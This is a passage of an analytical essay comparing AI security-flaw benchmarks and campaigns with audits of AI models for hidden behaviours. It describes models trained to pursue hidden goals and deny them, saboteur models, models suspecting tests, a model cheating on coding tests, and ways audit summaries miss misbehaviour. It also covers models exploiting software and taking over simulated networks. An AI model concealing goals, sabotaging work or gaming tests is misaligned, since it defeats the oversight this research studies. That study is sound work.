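
In more than half of its successes, each model repaired a flaw other than the intended one. These successes are real and show that the models can find memory errors in large projects without being told where to look. But GPT-5.4's 65.9% is the share of tasks in which it found and repaired a flaw, not the share of flaws it found. The 22.2% is closer to sensitivity because it covers only the one intended flaw in each task.

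Even that figure probably understates what the model could find, because an agent can stop after its first success. Satisfaction of search in radiology was originally explained in a similar way, except that here the task allows the agent to stop. Shi and colleagues suggest asking agents to find as many flaws as possible.

Opus 4.6 crashed the program in 39.7% of tasks with a cost limit and 66.3% without one. Many of its failures within the limit were therefore due to the model's price rather than inability.

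When Opus 4.5 failed a task, a second attempt without guidance usually failed too, because the agent tended to repeat similar mistakes. Starting a new attempt with a summary of the first and an explanation of why it had failed raised the overall success rate from 34.1% to 41.2%.

Shi and colleagues also read 200 of Opus 4.5's runs to see what went wrong. Some agents found the vulnerable code but could not work out how an input would reach it. Others filled their memory with long files, gave up after a few ideas, or tried arbitrary inputs. Shi and colleagues do not report how common each problem was. They also describe successful agents as starting from keywords in a description of the vulnerability, but the full version of the task withholds that description, so some of the runs may come from a different version.

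The two CyberGym benchmarks cover only flaws that a sanitizer can detect. This excludes a missing permission check, like the one in Semgrep's whole-codebase test, because it does not make a program crash. OSS-Fuzz had found the flaws in both benchmarks, so they may differ from the flaws a person would find by reading the code.

### The Mythos Preview campaign

Anthropic used its model to search for flaws that nobody had reported, which the model can't have memorized. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) explains that earlier benchmarks had become too easy and that a model might remember their answers.

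The campaign divided the search among many agents. Mythos Preview first rated each file in a project from 1 to 5 for how likely it was to contain an interesting flaw. A file that only defines constants would get a 1, and one that processes data from the internet might get a 5. Agents then focused on one file each, with the highest-rated files going first. Each agent was briefly instructed to find a vulnerability and could read the code, run the program and test its suspicions. Finally, another agent judged whether the flaw in each report was real and important.

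| Stage | Who or what did the work | Step |
|---|---|---|
| Rating the files | Mythos Preview | Localization among files |
| Examining one file | A separate Mythos Preview agent for each file | Localization within the file, then recognition |
| Confirming the flaw | The same agent, by running the program with a sanitizer | Judgment and demonstration |
| Filtering the reports | Another Mythos Preview agent | Judgment of whether the flaw is real and important |
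| Checking serious reports before sending them | Professional security contractors | Judgment |

Almost all of the flaws came from runs in which nobody intervened after the first instruction. But the scaffold did part of the search by spreading the agents across the files, and a single agent that had to choose where to look in the whole project might have done worse.

The evidence is strongest for confirmation. For memory errors, a crash under a sanitizer is close to proof. All 112 flaws that the earlier model Opus 4.6 reported to Firefox's makers turned out to be real, and Carlini and colleagues had not found a false alarm among Mythos Preview's reports on FFmpeg. They give no comparable figure for the file ratings, such as how often a file with a serious flaw received a low one. A rating that was too low could delay or prevent the search of a vulnerable file, and readers could not tell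 this from the list of discoveries.

#### What the OpenBSD flaw cost

The campaign ran its agents on OpenBSD about a thousand times, for less than $20,000 in total, and found the 27-year-old flaw that AISLE later used in its tests, along with several dozen others. The run that found the old flaw cost less than $50, but Carlini and colleagues point out that this figure makes sense only in hindsight. Nobody knew beforehand which run would succeed, so a buyer would have had to pay for the unsuccessful ones too. If there were 40 findings in total, the average cost was about $500 each.

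One success in a thousand runs also does not show whether the flaw was hard to reach or hard to recognize. If only one agent examined the right file, that agent found the flaw on its first attempt, and most of the cost went on examining other places. If 50 agents examined that file and 49 missed the flaw, it was hard to recognize or demonstrate. AISLE's isolated-function test suggests that recognition was hard for many small models, but does not show how hard it was for Mythos Preview.

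#### Comparisons with the earlier model

Two comparisons between Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 help separate finding flaws from exploiting them. In the first, each model ran once on each of about 7,000 entry points, the places where a program accepts input, in roughly a thousand open-source projects. Opus 4.6 caused about 250 to 275 crashes in the two least serious categories, and Mythos Preview caused 595. Mythos Preview also took full control of ten programs, while Opus 4.6 took control of none.

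In the second comparison, the models tried to build working exploits for flaws that Opus 4.6 had already found in Firefox. Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, and Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times.

Mythos Preview's advantage was therefore roughly twofold when it had to find a flaw and cause a crash, and about ninetyfold when it had to exploit known flaws. The tasks differ in too many ways for these ratios to measure skill precisely, but they suggest that the model improved much more at exploiting flaws than at finding them. Epoch AI, using public evidence, similarly judged that the advance in exploitation was clear but the size of the advance in discovery was uncertain.

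#### The check on severity

Carlini and colleagues report that contractors reviewed 198 of the vulnerability reports by hand. The contractors assigned the same severity as the model in 89% of cases and were within one level in 98%. At those rates, they disagreed with the model on about 22 reports, and by more than one level on about four of those.

This agreement is good evidence that the model can judge how serious a flaw is after finding it. It is weaker evidence about the campaign's other findings, because Anthropic sends contractors the flaws it considers most severe. A serious flaw that the model rated as minor would be less likely to reach them. The agreement may also be somewhat too high if the contractors saw the model's rating before choosing their own.

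### Why a campaign cannot give sensitivity

As with a scan of any large codebase, nobody knows how many flaws a campaign missed. Suppose Mythos Preview found 40 flaws in OpenBSD. Its sensitivity would be 80% if OpenBSD had 50 flaws and 4% if it had 1,000, but the campaign would look equally successful in both cases.

Mythos Preview caused a crash at about 9% of the 7,000 entry points. At the rest, it may have missed a flaw or there may have been none to find. This crash rate is useful for comparing models on the same programs, but it doesn't measure how much either model missed.

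A campaign also hides some failures that happen after discovery. The final agent was supposed to discard flaws that were technically real but would affect almost nobody. If it also discarded an important one, the public record would look the same as if no agent had found it.

Researchers can roughly estimate the total number of flaws by comparing two searches, much as ecologists estimate an animal population by seeing how many marked animals they catch again. Wang and colleagues had agents look for new flaws in the latest versions of 431 projects. GPT-4.1 found 7 previously unknown flaws, and GPT-5 found 22, including 4 (57%) of GPT-4.1's 7. If GPT-5's sensitivity were 57%, there would be about 22 / 0.57, or 39, flaws in total.

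This estimate assumes that every flaw is equally easy to find and that the two models search independently, and neither assumption is likely to hold. Both models probably find the obvious flaws and miss the subtle ones, so the true total is probably well above 39 and GPT-5's sensitivity well below 57%. An overlap of four flaws is also too small for a precise estimate.

A campaign could mix old versions of programs with known flaws into its targets, so that some targets have a known answer, as in VLoc Bench.

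### What maintainers say about the reports

The people who receive the reports can say how many are correct and useful. Curl's maintainer praised the accuracy of Mythos Preview's bug reports but was less impressed by its security findings, which Epoch AI summarizes as one low-severity vulnerability and four false alarms. The praise may have been mainly for the roughly twenty ordinary bugs in the report. The maintainer saw no evidence that the new setup was better at finding issues than the AI tools that had examined curl earlier.

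Epoch AI takes the curl result as a sign that earlier AI tools had already found whatever Mythos Preview could have found there. That is plausible, since curl is among the most heavily checked programs in the world. But a single new vulnerability could also mean that many remained and Mythos Preview missed nearly all of them. The maintainer can't tell from the report which explanation is right.

Organizations in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme that gives selected partners early access to the model, were more enthusiastic. After one month, Anthropic wrote that its partners had together found more than ten thousand high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities. Cloudflare, which runs internet infrastructure, had found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical. Its team considered the model's false-positive rate better than human testers'.

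Epoch AI collected other partners' accounts. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, considered Mythos Preview as good as elite security researchers but said the model had not found entirely new classes of flaw. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, said models including Mythos Preview had done the equivalent of a year's security testing in less than three weeks.

These accounts are good evidence that the model was useful, because they come from organizations that knew their own code and could check the findings. They are weaker evidence that it found flaws better than earlier models, because Project Glasswing also paid for a larger search, with up to $100 million in usage credits. The same limitation applies to the increase in publicly recorded high and critical vulnerabilities at 21 organizations, which were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May.

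Carlini and colleagues say that contractors validate reports before Anthropic sends them to open-source maintainers. If a project receives only good reports, that therefore reflects the judgment of both the model and the contractors. Maintainers had also fully repaired fewer than 1% of the potential vulnerabilities when the campaign became public, so they had yet to judge most of the findings.

### Claims that a model can attack on its own

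Companies and governments also use outcome tests to decide whether a model can carry out cyberattacks without human help. Not knowing how many flaws the model missed matters less for this purpose, because an attacker may need only one way into a system. A model with low sensitivity can therefore be dangerous even if it would be poor at defense, where the goal is to find every flaw.

In April 2025, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities, defined "Critical", its highest level of cyber risk, by either of two criteria. The first is that a model, given tools, can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems without human intervention. The second is that it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a broad goal. The first criterion requires the model to find flaws by itself,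 but neither limits how many flaws it may miss.

A high score on an exploit test does not by itself show that a model meets this definition. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 100% on ExploitBench. According to Epoch AI, the model in that benchmark receives descriptions of 41 real vulnerabilities in the part of a browser that runs JavaScript and has to exploit them. A perfect score shows that the model can exploit these flaws once someone has found and described them, but not whether it would have found any of them itself.

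| Test | What the model receives | What it still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| CyberGym, Level 1 | The code and a description of one flaw | Find the exact place and cause a crash |
| BountyBench, Exploit | The code, a running system and a full report | Exploit the flaw |
| ExploitBench | A description of a known flaw | Exploit it as far as possible |
| CVE-Bench, as OpenAI runs it | A web application, without its source code or a description of the flaw | Find a flaw and exploit it |
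| SCONE-Bench | The code of a financial program that attackers have already exploited | Find the flaw and exploit it |
| UK AI Security Institute cyber ranges | Access to a simulated network and a goal | Find and carry out a whole chain of steps |

In SCONE-Bench, the model has to find the flaw itself, but every program has one that somebody exploited between 2020 and 2025. Mythos Preview exploited all the vulnerabilities in the test. A model that assumed every program was vulnerable would be right about every program in this test, so the result does not show how Mythos Preview would behave with a program that has no flaw.

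Cyber ranges are closer to a real attack. Epoch AI describes them as simulated networks in which an agent must move through several machines in sequence. The institute counts how many steps the agent completes, so a failed run shows how far the agent got, but not whether it overlooked the next weakness or found it and could not use it. On one range, Cooling Tower, Mythos Preview completed the whole sequence in three of ten attempts, and every other model tested at that time failed all ten.

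In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute reports that both OpenAI models took over its hardest simulated company network in every completed run. The institute had hardened the network and planted no way in, so the models had to find their own. It thinks the result supports OpenAI's "Critical" rating of both models.

A mistake in the test's setup gave the models more access at the start than the institute had intended, which may have spared them part of the search. No defenders were trying to stop them, so mistakes were less likely to end an attack. The institute had also switched off the safeguards that normally make the models refuse such work. The result is strong evidence that the models can find and complete an attack from that starting point, but weaker evidence that they can do so from outside a network that people are watching.

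The choice of tests also affects estimates of how far one group of models is behind another. In June 2026, Epoch AI combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into an index and found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months. Most of those benchmarks measure how well a model builds exploits. At the time, the best models had nearly solved every benchmark Epoch AI knew of for finding flaws in source code.

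In October, the group estimated that models with freely downloadable weights were six to seven months behind the best closed models in cybersecurity. If that estimate also relies mainly on exploit tests, it is weak evidence of how far behind those models are at finding flaws. That gap could be smaller, since several small downloadable models recognized the FreeBSD flaw when Fort showed them the right function. It could also be larger, because an agent searching a whole codebase has to keep making good choices over a long run, which Fort's test did not measure.

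## Audits of AI models

As with flaws in a large codebase, nobody knows how many hidden behaviours an ordinary AI model has. Researchers get around this with auditing games, in which they train a behaviour into a model and ask auditors to find it without telling them what it is. The planted behaviour serves as an answer key, like the artificial nodules that Rubin and colleagues placed in lung scans.

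### The three steps in an audit

An auditor can look for a hidden behaviour by prompting the model, reading transcripts of its earlier conversations, examining the numerical signals inside the network as it processes text, or searching its training data.

Recognition can be hard when each answer looks harmless by itself. If a model adds chocolate to a cake recipe, an auditor will probably think nothing of it, but chocolate in an omelette is easier to notice.

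Models choose their words partly at random, so the auditor has to judge whether an odd answer was a fluke or would happen again. If it does happen again, the auditor also has to work out why. The chocolate could be a harmless habit, or it could come from a goal that also affects the model's medical advice. Radiologists in a nodule study only have to mark the nodule, so their scores don't measure how well they identify causes.

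### Four teams and one hidden goal

Marks and colleagues ran an auditing game in 2025 that later studies have reused. Their model had a hidden goal of pleasing its reward model, a program that scores a model's answers during training. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes how the researchers planted this goal. They first trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 on invented documents about a fictional Oxford study, which listed 52 preferences that all reward models supposedly share. These include a harmless liking for chocolate in recipes and a harmful dislike of advice to see a doctor. The researchers then trained the model to act on 47 of these preferences and to conceal doing so.

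Four teams of people investigated the model without knowing the goal, and three identified it. The successful teams could examine the model's internal signals and its training data, while the fourth could only prompt the model and read its answers. Because only one team had such limited access, the game can't show how much of its failure came from that limit and how much from skill or luck. The limit plausibly mattered, though, because that team had to bring out the model's odd preferences in conversation and then guess what connected them, while the others could also look for documents that described the connection.

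### Agents as auditors

Researchers can measure how often an agent succeeds by having it play the same game repeatedly, because it can start afresh each time, whereas a person would already know the answer on the second attempt.

Anthropic gave the same challenge to an investigator agent with tools for chatting with the model, analysing its training data and examining its internal signals. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that the agent identified the goal in 13% of runs under realistic conditions and tended to fixate on its early hypotheses. When the researchers ran many agents in parallel and combined their findings, the success rate rose to 42%.

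Four independent attempts with a 13% chance each would include at least one success 43% of the time (1 − 0.87⁴). The higher figure could therefore come from starting in more places, without any single investigation improving, as long as the system that combined the findings could identify the correct one. Anthropic also used this game while developing the agent, so the agent may do worse on an unfamiliar one.

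Anthropic tested two other agents on narrower tasks:

| Agent | What it receives | What it must do | Result | Main step tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investigator | A model with a hidden goal | Name the goal | 13%, or 42% with many agents in parallel | All three |
| Evaluation agent | A description of a behaviour | Build a test that tells models with the behaviour from models without it | 88% of runs | Judgment, once somebody has named the behaviour |
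| Red-teaming agent | Models with planted behaviours, which nobody describes to it | Produce conversations that show them | 7 of 10 behaviours | Localization |

The evaluation agent's task is the closest to a test with patched twins, because it includes models without the behaviour. Most of the agent's failures involved a few subtle or rare behaviours. Its 88% success rate doesn't measure how well it would do in an open-ended audit, where much of the work is finding out which behaviour to test for.

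The red-teaming agent has hundreds of conversations with a model, and a person then has to review the many that might be concerning. The reviewer therefore does some of the recognition and most of the judgment. Ten behaviours are also too few for a precise estimate. A result of 7 out of 10 is compatible with a true rate between about 35% and 93%.

#### More data and worse results

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues repeated the game in 2026 with a newer model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, as the auditor. They chose it because it had no knowledge of the original study. Agents that could search only the data from the first stage of training, which contained the invented Oxford documents, did better than agents that could also search the data from later stages.

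Agents with the full training data mostly searched the data from later training, seemingly because they expected the problem to come from there. Agents with only the early data often searched for "reward model" or something similar and found the documents almost immediately. Agents with the full data could have run the same search, so this was clearly a failure of localization.

The study also tested a new tool called a natural language autoencoder, which consists of two models. One turns the signals at a single point in the network into a written description, and the other tries to rebuild the signals from that description. Researchers train the two together so that the rebuilt signals match the originals as closely as possible.

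Agents with this tool could identify the hidden goal without searching any training data. In a typical success, the agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, applied the tool to the answer, and read a description that linked the chocolate to known biases of reward models. But the tool did not help agents find significantly more of the model's odd preferences. It mainly helped with one part of judgment, explaining preferences the agents had already noticed.

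An agent using this tool still has to apply it in the right place. References to reward models appeared most often in the tool's descriptions of the point where the model's answer begins. When the researchers trained the tool on signals from a later part of the network, its descriptions mentioned specific preferences but not reward models.

The researchers found a similar limit when they used the tool to check whether models suspected they were being tested. They applied it to only 50 points in each response. In one test about blackmail, the tool detected this suspicion less often than a grader who read the text, probably because the model stated its suspicion in a short passage of a response thousands of tokens long, and the 50 points usually missed the passage. Even points right next to the passage gave no sign of the suspicion.

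The descriptions can also be wrong. For example, the tool may correctly indicate that a text concerns a historical dynasty but name a king the text never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore look for themes that recur at neighbouring points and check important findings by other methods.

### AuditBench and the gap between a tool and its user

A single planted goal can't show which auditing tools work in general, so *AuditBench* uses 56 models and 14 planted behaviours. These include subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions and giving only positive feedback to researchers at Anthropic.

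Each behaviour appears in four models. The researchers trained it into each model using either conversations that demonstrate it or invented documents that describe it. They then used one of two methods to train the model not to confess to the behaviour. This extra training was necessary because, as *AuditBench* reports, models trained on documents had previously confessed in response to about 51% of test prompts, and models trained on conversations in response to about 9%.

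The auditor is an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5. It investigates each model 16 times with each set of tools and ends each run with up to ten guesses. The run succeeds if any guess matches the planted behaviour. Wrong guesses aren't penalized and every model has a planted behaviour, so the score measures sensitivity under a generous rule. It doesn't measure how often the agent would report a problem in a sound model.

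| What the agent has besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| One of three special ways of prompting, which the agent has to operate itself | 34.5–35.0% |
| The same, with another model writing many varied prompts: opening words for the answer | 51.6% |
| The same: the model writes the user's messages | 53.2% |
| The same: the model continues plain text | 58.0% |
| Summaries of conversations produced by Petri, another auditing agent | 30.9% |
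| A copy of each answer with the internal signals shifted towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three special prompting methods were almost useless when the agent had to decide when to use them and what to enter. When another model wrote 20 or 100 varied prompts and returned all the results together, the same methods raised the success rate by 16 points or more. Part of this gain may come from collecting more answers, since the test did not give the agent the same number of answers in both setups.

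#### Why useful tools may not help

*AuditBench* calls this problem the tool-to-agent gap. To test a tool without an investigator, the researchers ran it on fixed prompts and gave the output to a model, which guessed the planted behaviour. They also asked another model, which knew the behaviour, whether each piece of output was strong evidence for it. This second check shows whether the output contains the evidence, but not whether an agent that doesn't know the answer would notice it.

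Agents often failed because they didn't use a tool enough. In most of the runs that offered the plain-text tool, they never called it. They also used other tools badly. For example, when they could write the opening words of an answer, they often chose words that the model would probably have used anyway. The automated version of the plain-text tool reliably revealed some behaviours that agents with the ordinary version found in only about 15% of runs. These are failures of localization, because the agent had a way to reach the evidence but did not use it.

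Other tools drew agents away from flaws they would otherwise have found. Agents that read Petri's summaries sent the model only about a third as many prompts of their own as agents without summaries. Half of these agents used those prompts to test ideas from the summaries, such as self-preservation, which agents without summaries almost never considered. With the summaries, agents detected a model's deference to mistaken users in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 without them, but they detected a planted concern for animal welfare in only 37 of 64 runs, compared with 60. Krupinski and colleagues found a similar effect in radiology, where circling an area of an image helped trainees find a tumour inside the circle but made them more likely to miss one just outside it.

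Shifting a model's signals towards honesty often made it report faults it did not have, and agents spent time investigating these false reports.

Sometimes the agents had the right evidence but misread it. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that only passed the tests. A tool showed active signals related to the format of competitive programming problems, but the agents asked general questions about puzzles and coding and never tried the right kind of problem. This was both weak recognition and a failure to search further. Another model became increasingly enthusiastic as a conversation went on. Petri's summaries described this directly, but the agents mistook it for flattery, which was a failure of judgment.

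The model that favours Anthropic researchers shows how much can depend on localization. Agents that could only chat with the model rarely identified the behaviour, because it acts normally unless the user mentions working at Anthropic. Another tool had the model write the user's side of conversations, and the model wrote users who said they worked there. The agents then tried saying this themselves, and identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another. Once they knew what triggered the behaviour, they nearly always recognized it and judged it correctly.

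The comparison between a tool alone and a tool with an agent is inexact. For example, the tests of some tools that read internal signals used one prompt, "What is your goal?", while the agent received results from 50 prompts. The researchers also tuned their tools on 12 of the 56 models, so the tools may do worse on new ones. Haiku 4.5 is a small model from 2025, and *AuditBench* suggests that more capable agents may need less help choosing how to use their tools.

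### Petri

Petri is an open-source auditing program that Anthropic released in October 2025. According to Anthropic, it has been part of the alignment assessment of every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. A user gives it short instructions, called seeds, that each describe a situation to explore. An auditor model simulates the situation, talks to the model under test and adjusts to its replies. A judge model then scores the transcripts for misaligned behaviour.

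| Part of Petri | What it does | Step it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Seed instructions | Choose the kind of situation | None: the person who writes the seeds does this part of localization |
| Auditor model | Looks for a conversation within that situation that brings out bad behaviour | Localization |
| Judge model | Notices bad behaviour in the transcript and scores it | Recognition, and some judgment |
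| Person or model that reads the results | Decides what the scores reveal about the model as a whole | Judgment |

#### What the seeds leave out

Seeds narrow the search much as cropping does for code, although the auditor still has a wide choice of what to say. At launch, Anthropic's *Petri* used 111 seeds on 14 leading models and brought out behaviours such as deception and attempts to undermine human oversight. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 scenarios, and the current version, Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, has more than 170 seeds.

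Every seed reflects a problem that somebody thought of beforehand. *AuditBench* attributes Petri's uneven results partly to its standard seeds, which mostly describe high-stakes opportunities for sabotage. An auditor that starts from such a seed is unlikely to bring up farm animals or recipes. A low score from Petri is therefore much weaker evidence about other situations than about those in the seeds. Anthropic makes a similar point about Bloom, a related tool that generates test scenarios from a configuration file, and asks users to publish that file whenever they cite a score.

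#### How the auditor affects the result

The auditor's instructions also affect how often a model misbehaves. *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies* describes Gram, a similar system used to audit Google's Gemini models. Its auditor can either simulate a situation and watch, or try to provoke bad behaviour. The models misbehaved in about 2–3% of scenarios overall, and in up to 8% when the auditor tried to provoke them.

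Provoking a model helps an auditor find out what it can do, but is less useful for measuring what it tends to do without provocation, especially since Petri's auditor sometimes writes misaligned reasoning at the start of the model's answer. Gram has a separate step for finding the cause of misbehaviour, in which researchers reproduce it in a fixed setting, then change parts of that setting to see which ones affect the behaviour.

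#### When the judge is right and the summary is wrong

In January 2026, Anthropic tested the whole process with a blind game, described in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026). The team trained three models to sabotage work at Anthropic and prepared two benign ones for comparison. Petri produced about 2,100 transcripts from about 700 seeds. A researcher who did not know which models were which had two hours to review the results and identified all five correctly.

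Petri's automated report and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs, although its localization and recognition had worked for the other two. Their transcripts contained sabotage and even stated intentions to sabotage, and the judge almost always flagged them. But the overall summary omitted this evidence, and the two models' average scores were no worse than those of the benign models.

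An average can hide a few serious cases. Suppose 20 of 2,100 transcripts score 10 for sabotage and the others average 2. The overall average is then only 2.08. In this audit, the benign models also misbehaved in scattered, erratic ways, which made such a small difference even harder to see. The researcher succeeded by reading the transcripts with the highest scores.

The benign models behaved unusually badly. If they had behaved as well as Anthropic's released models, the scores alone would have been enough to identify all three saboteurs. But the researchers had not trained the saboteurs to hide, so they were easier to catch than a more careful model would be. The result is good evidence that this kind of audit can catch open sabotage when a person reads the transcripts, but weak evidence about models that conceal what they are doing.

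### Finding the faulty step in a transcript

Petri's judge has to find the important passage in a transcript that someone else selected. Two benchmarks from 2025 test a similar skill using agents' ordinary mistakes.

*TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) collected 148 transcripts of agents that were fixing software or looking for information. Experts marked 841 errors in them, and 575 of the 1,987 recorded steps contained at least one. Models had to give both the location and the type of each error. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 11% on this combined measure.

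The combined score can't distinguish a model that overlooked a faulty step from one that found the step but mislabeled the error. Some transcripts were also longer than the models could process at once, so a model may not have received all the evidence. All the models tested are now well over a year old, so the 11% is a poor guide to current systems.

To spot some of these errors, the judge has to connect distant passages in the transcript. In one case, an agent printed a program's entire output, which looks harmless unless the judge remembers an earlier instruction to print no more than 500 characters. A code reviewer must make a similar connection to find a use-after-free flaw.

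*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) examines teams of agents that failed at a task. A model must name the agent responsible and the step where the decisive mistake happened. The study compares three ways of searching the transcript:

- The model reads the whole transcript at once.
- The model reads one step at a time and stops when it thinks it has found the mistake.
- The model reads the whole transcript, decides which half contains the mistake, and repeats this with smaller and smaller parts.

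Reading a transcript one step at a time makes it hard to skip anything, but a false alarm ends the search early. If the model wrongly flags 5% of sound steps and the mistake is in step 20, it has a 38% chance of reaching it (0.95¹⁹). Repeatedly halving a 64-step transcript takes only six decisions, but all six must be right. If each is right 90% of the time, the model finds the mistake 53% of the time (0.9⁶). In both methods, the model's judgments determine where it looks next, so a model with poor judgment will also look in the wrong place.

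Such benchmarks are an imperfect substitute for testing a judge in an audit. When an agent uses the wrong tool, the mistake usually shows in the transcript, but a model with a hidden goal may give a series of answers that all look reasonable. Errors are also common in *TRAIL*'s transcripts, where about 29% of steps contain one, whereas an auditor may have to read thousands of transcripts to find a few that matter.

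### Where the analogy weakens for models

#### The space of prompts has no edge

Researchers could calculate how much of the lung each radiologist had searched because the lung has a known volume. A repository likewise has a known number of files. An auditor of an AI model can count the seeds and transcripts but can't calculate what share of all possible prompts they cover, because people can always write another prompt or continue a conversation.

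More transcripts help only if they cover the situations in which the model misbehaves. Suppose a model misbehaves in one in 1,000 conversations of a certain kind. If all 2,100 conversations in an audit are of that kind, there is an 88% chance that at least one shows the misbehaviour. If only 5% are, the chance falls to about 10%. A thorough judge can't make up for this, because most audits with so few relevant conversations would contain no misbehaviour to notice.

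Training data is finite, and so are the signals inside a network for any one prompt. By examining them, an auditor may find signs of a behaviour without first finding the prompt that triggers it. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked the model general questions such as "What is your hidden goal?", their tool sometimes produced descriptions that named the fictional Oxford study. An auditor outside the company that made the model may not have access to its internal signals or training data.

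#### The model may react to the audit

A model may behave differently if it recognizes a test, whereas a growth in the lung doesn't change when a radiologist looks at it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for signs that Claude Opus 4.6 suspected a test in 16 evaluations. In ten of them, their tool found such signs in more than 5% of transcripts. In seven of those ten, the model never mentioned this suspicion in its answers. These figures don't reliably estimate how often the model believed it was in a test, but the signs became more or less common as expected when the researchers changed how realistic the prompts were.

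Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) measured how easily Petri's transcripts can be told apart from real use. When they gave the auditor real system prompts, tool definitions and code, the average score on their measure of realism rose from 4.6% to 32.8%. The rate at which models cheated on their tasks did not change significantly. Either the artificial settings had not been affecting the models' behaviour much, or the new settings were still not convincing enough to change it.

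#### Some faults are not in any one place

A model may do slightly worse work than it could on certain tasks without doing anything clearly wrong. Each answer then looks like an honest mistake, and the evidence is a difference in average performance over many tasks. Treutlein and colleagues expect this to be much harder to detect than open sabotage, and have not seen their automated auditors investigate it effectively. An auditor has no single transcript to find and recognize, so dividing the work into localization, recognition and judgment is of limited use here.

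#### Planted faults may be easier or harder to find

How researchers plant a behaviour strongly affects how hard it is to find. Averaged over all tools, *AuditBench*'s agents succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest type of model, which had learned from documents. They succeeded in 22.2% of runs on the hardest type, which had learned the same 14 behaviours from conversations and then received the stronger training against confession. On the hardest type, 9 of the 12 added tools did worse than ordinary chat.

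Even the same goal can be harder to find in another model. In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) recreated the hidden goal from the game by Marks and colleagues in a version of Llama 3.3. Asking the original model to write the user's next message revealed something about the biases in 1.2% of attempts, and asking it to continue a description of an assistant's strange behaviour did so in 11.4%. Neither method worked on the replica after it was trained not to confess.

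Planted behaviours may be easier to find than natural ones because training a model on one narrow behaviour can leave obvious traces in its internal signals. But they may also be harder to find because researchers train models to deny them, which would not happen with an accidental fault. These effects could vary between tools, so the tool that is best at finding planted behaviours may not be the best at finding natural ones.

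*AuditBench* also contained an accidental fault. After the first round of investigations, the researchers had a model scan 11,060 transcripts for behaviours they had not planted. In 20.3% of a sample, a model finished its answer and then also wrote the user's reply. The researchers traced this to a mistake in the training data, corrected it, retrained the affected models and repeated the experiments. An investigator that reported this fault would have received no credit, because only finding the planted behaviour counted as a success.

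Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe another naturally occurring fault. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. Anyone reading the answer could see the fault, so the difficulty was in explaining it. Their tool's descriptions suggested that the model was fixated on the idea that the user's first language was Russian. This led the researchers to faulty training data, in which somebody had translated the prompts into English but left the answers in the original language.
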